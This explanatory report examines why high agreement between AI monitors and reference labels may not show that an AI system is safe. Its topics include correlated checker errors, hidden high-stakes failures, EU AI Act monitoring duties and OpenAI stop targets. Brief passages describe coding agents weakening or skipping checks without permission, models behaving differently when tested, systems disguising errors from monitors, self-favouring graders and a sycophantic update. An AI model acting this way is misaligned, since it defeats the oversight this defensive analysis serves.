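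OpenAI has also set a target for how quickly it can stop a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on those safeguards, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without internet access and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

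The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Suppose a monitor takes five minutes to flag a problem, the case takes 30 minutes to reach a person, and that person takes ten minutes to decide. The model would run for more than 45 minutes after the problem began, and a faster stop would barely shorten that. An automatic stop avoids the wait for a person, but it suits only conditions that cause few false alarms, such as an internet connection that should never exist. A dashboard should show how long each problem lasted and how long each step took.

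### Monitoring plans under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must base this monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The article sets no error rates or alert thresholds, so providers have to choose and justify their own.

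The performance monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lawmakers had postponed other rules for high-risk systems the month before, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not apply to it.

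Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Until then, the monitoring is supposed to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The position of stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is less clear, because Article 72 was not postponed but the rules that define which systems are high-risk were.

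## Whether high agreement shows safe behaviour

The monitor in the running example matches the truth on 98.6% of outputs. A company that concludes from this figure that its system behaves safely relies on five premises, any of which could be false while agreement stays high.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reference labels are right | The people or models that supplied them made mistakes or were too lenient |
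| The checks make independent errors | Two checks pass the same harmful output |
| The checked outputs include the harmful cases | The sample or the error definitions leave them out |
| The score weights errors by harm | Thousands of easy successes outweigh a few serious failures |
| The system behaves the same way when nobody is checking | It behaves better on inputs that look like tests |

### When the reference is wrong

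A system that shares a mistake with its answer key can score higher than one that answers correctly. In Ahuja's test of financial document tasks, one answer key wrongly listed a client as meeting legal size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for the correct answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. The data passed every automated check, and Ahuja found the fault only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

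A reference can also be too lenient without containing an obvious mistake. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would ask for the missing information or make its uncertainty clear, while an unsafe one would answer confidently anyway. Four models from different companies replied to each conversation, and one model from each of those companies graded the 200 replies. Three physicians, including Afrasyab, then judged 50 of the replies without seeing the graders' verdicts.

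| Who judged | Share of the 50 replies rated appropriate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Independent clinician (more lenient) | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Independent clinician (stricter) | 52% |

Pairs of graders agreed on 88% of the 200 replies on average, while the two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of the 50 they graded. But all four graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Only GPT-5.5 clearly differed from the more lenient one.

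Adding graders did not solve the problem. A rule that passed any reply approved by at least two of the four graders let through 16 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, compared with nine for Grok alone. Requiring all four to approve reduced the number to eight, still about a quarter of the 31 replies that passed. With only 50 replies, the study can't establish which rule is best. Some of the shortened messages could still be answered, so a confident reply to them wasn't necessarily unsafe.

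### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, or 10 of the 1,000 errors in the running example. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also covers correlated mistakes. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between misses, then:

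joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, so both checkers miss 55 errors. The second checker catches 45% of the errors that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the two were independent. Yet they agree more often, giving the same verdict on 91% of the harmful errors instead of 82%. An operator who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse pair.

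Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

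More capable checkers can still be worth using even if they often miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss only 2% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, the joint miss rate is 1.6%, far below 5.5%. But the second checker catches only a fifth of the errors the first one misses.

The same problem limits large panels. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the reference. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

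effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more such judges would never raise the formula's result above about 2.6 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

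Correlations between pairs of checkers also don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose there are four equally common types of harmful error, and two panels that each have three checkers, A, B and C.

| Type of error | Who misses it in the first team | Who misses it in the second team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

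In both teams, each checker misses half of the errors and each pair jointly misses a quarter, so the misses of any two teammates are uncorrelated. But a quarter of all errors get past the whole first team, and none get past the whole second team.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the size of the effect. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0–8.1%). Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. An operator with several checks should therefore use a labelled set to count directly the cases that all of them get wrong. People should also read those cases, because a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

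### Whether a different kind of checker helps

Operators often choose a checker from a different developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes of the internal activity of 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so choosing an accurate checker mattered more than choosing one from another family.

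Checkers that use different methods may be less correlated. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers. The reviewers they tested included Claude Code with detailed instructions and their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves the papers a manuscript cites. On the astrophysics papers, correlations between six reviewing set-ups ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, not much lower than among Kohli's judges. But the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was only about 0.04 on both numerical errors and citation errors.

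The last column of this table follows from the published detection rates and correlations.

| Type of planted error | Skepthical missed | Claude Code missed | Both missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Numerical | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| Citation | 53% | 73% | 40% |

The two systems were almost independent on both types of error, but this helped much more with errors in numbers. Both were poor at finding citation errors, so both missed many of the same ones by chance alone.

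Pooling the findings of several reviewers can catch more errors than taking a vote, because an error is caught if any one reviewer finds it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system found 71 of 100 planted errors and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for all of them. Pooling also produces more false alarms, which the first study did not measure. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of the 99,000 good outputs in the running example, and do so independently, people have to review about 1,970 false alarms instead of the 990 from one monitor.

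Testing two checkers on opposite claims can reveal some of their shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge such claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, the error looks like agreement on the truth. Depending on the models and data, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It therefore gives only a minimum for shared error, so a low result doesn't show that two checkers are reliable.

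### Harmful cases that never enter the score

The seven planted errors that no AI reviewer found were all made by deleting information from the paper. If the test had contained only inserted mistakes, the reviewers together would have found every error. A definition can exclude harmful cases in the same way. For example, the grader for the food-ordering agent had no category for safety.

Filtering can also remove cases from the score. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes an AI code-review system that discards doubtful findings before people see them. In one early trial, the system kept a finding only if models from different families agreed on it. The error rate fell, but so did the number of accepted findings, from eight to six. One trial proves little, but it illustrates a limit of the error rate, which covers only the findings that the system kept and so doesn't show how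 many of the discarded ones were real. An operator can estimate that number by checking a random sample of the discarded findings.

### Averages that hide serious failures

Suppose a system is right in 99.5% of routine cases but only 70% of high-stakes ones.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 98,000 | 99.5% | 490 |
| High-stakes | 2,000 | 70.0% | 600 |
| All | 100,000 | 98.9% | 1,090 |

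High-stakes cases make up 2% of cases but account for 55% of the errors. Even if the system got every high-stakes case wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 97.5%. An update that raised routine accuracy to 99.9% but lowered high-stakes accuracy to 55% would look like an improvement, because overall accuracy would rise to 99.0%.

One of the four models Ahuja tested had a weakness of this kind. It scored 92.7% across six document tasks, only about three to four percentage points behind the other three. On reconciliation, which means checking whether a closing balance matches the opening balance and the transactions in between, it scored 31.9%, while the others scored between 91.7% and 98.6%. It did no better than chance at deciding whether the accounts matched, and it gave the correct discrepancy even less often. A firm that chose the model by its overall score could end up using it for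 reconciliation.

Waymo's driverless cars are an example from real operation. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) gives the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on November 11, after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The department called such incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

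Earlier incidents had pointed to the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo describes six events in April when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix.

The low crash rate and the construction-zone problem can both be real. According to Waymo, the incidents that led to California's order caused no collisions or injuries, so they could not have raised the injury-crash rate. Even if one had injured a worker, a single crash would barely change an average over 270 million miles. The percentage of encountered closures that the cars wrongly entered would be a more informative measure of this hazard. The injury-crash rate is better evidence of safety than an agreement rate because it counts actual harm rather than matching verdicts, but it still did not reflect this problem.

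### Behaviour when nobody is checking

Agreement rates come from outputs that a person or a program has checked. If an operator picks a random sample of live traffic after the system has responded, the system can't adjust its behaviour to the selection, so the sample should represent the rest of that traffic. A system that can recognize a test could behave differently during it, so the test results may not represent live traffic. OpenAI's detector could easily tell most evaluations from real conversations, which suggests that a model could in principle do so too. This doesn't show that any model acts on the difference.

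Agents sometimes work around checks during ordinary use. Transluce found severe cases of coding agents weakening or skipping a check without permission in about 2% of public sessions. It could count these cases only because the sessions left a record. Some of an agent's work may leave no record that the monitor can read, so there are no verdicts to compare and an agreement rate can't cover that work.

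A direct test would keep the task the same and change only the signs that the system is being observed, such as exam-style formatting or a notice that someone will review the work. If misconduct became more common without those signs, the agreement rate from observed runs would overstate how safely the system behaves without them. If it didn't, the result would apply only to the signs the testers changed.

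### When agreement becomes the target

An agreement score becomes weaker evidence once developers use it to improve the system. Suppose they keep changing the system in the running example until reviewers confirm none of the monitor's flags. The new version may have stopped making the 600 errors that the monitor used to catch, or it may still make them in a form that the monitor doesn't recognize.

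| | Before | Errors removed | Errors disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Flags | 1,590 | 990 | 990 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor's recall | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitor's agreement with the truth | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Errors expected in 1,000 random unflagged outputs | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Operators can't tell the two outcomes apart from the flags alone, but they can by auditing enough unflagged outputs. Even if the developers did remove 600 errors, the monitor is now useless for finding the other 400, although its agreement with the truth is unchanged.

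The code-repair experiment described earlier showed a mild form of this effect. Once the system had used the AI-written tests to revise its patch, passing those tests was weaker evidence that the patch was correct. The sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar problem, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it.

Choosing a model by a grader's approval can also favour models that make the same mistakes as the grader. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. A developer who relied on this grader to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate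 model. All nine graders tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

In the medical study, GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies to be unsafe, while the other three graders judged 30% of them unsafe on average. This difference changed its rank among the four models from second to third. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was generally a lenient grader. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimated that it favoured its own replies by about ten percentage points, though for this model the difference could be due to chance.

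These two studies tested graders' preferences, and neither trained a system against a grader over many rounds. They show that graders can reward something other than correctness, but not how far a system would learn to exploit this during training. Developers can limit the risk by keeping some checks out of training and model selection, and by replacing those checks once they have influenced a decision.

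### Where agreement is good evidence

High agreement is strong evidence when errors are common and the reference is right. A monitor that agrees with correct labels on a share *A* of outputs can have missed errors in at most 1 − *A* of them. If the prevalence of errors is *p*, then:

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*) / *p*

| Prevalence of errors | Lowest recall possible with 98.6% agreement |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0% |
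| 2% | 30% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 30% | 95% |

For an early prototype that gets 30% of its outputs wrong, 98.6% agreement guarantees that the monitor catches nearly all the errors. But for a mature product with a 1% error rate, the monitor could miss every error and still reach 98.6% agreement. The operator would need 99.9% agreement to guarantee that the monitor catches at least 90% of the errors.

Agreement between graders is also somewhat informative, even when they share errors. In the medical study, the stricter clinician approved 23 of the 31 replies that all four graders passed, but only 3 of the other 19. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items where all nine models agreed, compared with 72% overall. Disagreement is therefore an easy way to decide which outputs people should check first.

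Agreement between repeated answers from one model is a weaker signal. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions. In all 12 conditions tested, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when a model's answers agreed more, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Current models would get more of these questions right, but they can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

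Agreement rates are also useful for detecting regressions. If a new version's agreement with a fixed set of labels drops from 95% to 85%, something has probably changed, even if some of the labels are wrong, because both versions were compared with the same labels. An operator can run this comparison after every update for little more than the cost of the model calls, then have people review the outputs whose verdicts changed.

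### Evidence that a safety claim needs

To support a safety claim, the operator needs to know what share of known failures the checks catch in each category and at each severity, not just overall. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of all the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers, but only 18% of the citation errors. Severity matters too, since even the strongest systems found only 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. The operator also needs to test whatever decides whether a flag is correct. Kwon tested a scorer by mixing invented findings with real ones, and it rejected all 12 invented findings and kept 11 of 12 real ones.

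Showing that a system is safe from severe failures nobody has observed requires an upper bound on their rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted catastrophic errors. They then check 5,000 random outputs from a system where 2% of cases are high-stakes, and find no catastrophic errors. Only about 100 of those outputs would be high-stakes, so by the rule of three the rate among such cases could be as high as 3 / (0.9 × 100), or 3.3%, which is about 67 errors in every 2,000 high-stakes cases. If all 5,000 outputs were high-stakes and reviewers still found no catastrophic errors, the bound would fall to 0.07%, or about one in every 1,500.

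These bounds assume that the checks are independent. Kwon's scorer found no errors in 178 findings, but Kwon declined to treat the rule-of-three figure as an upper bound, partly because the findings came from repeated runs on only eight cases. The operator also has to restart the count after replacing the model or giving an agent access to a new tool, because clean checks of the old system don't bound the new system's failure rate.
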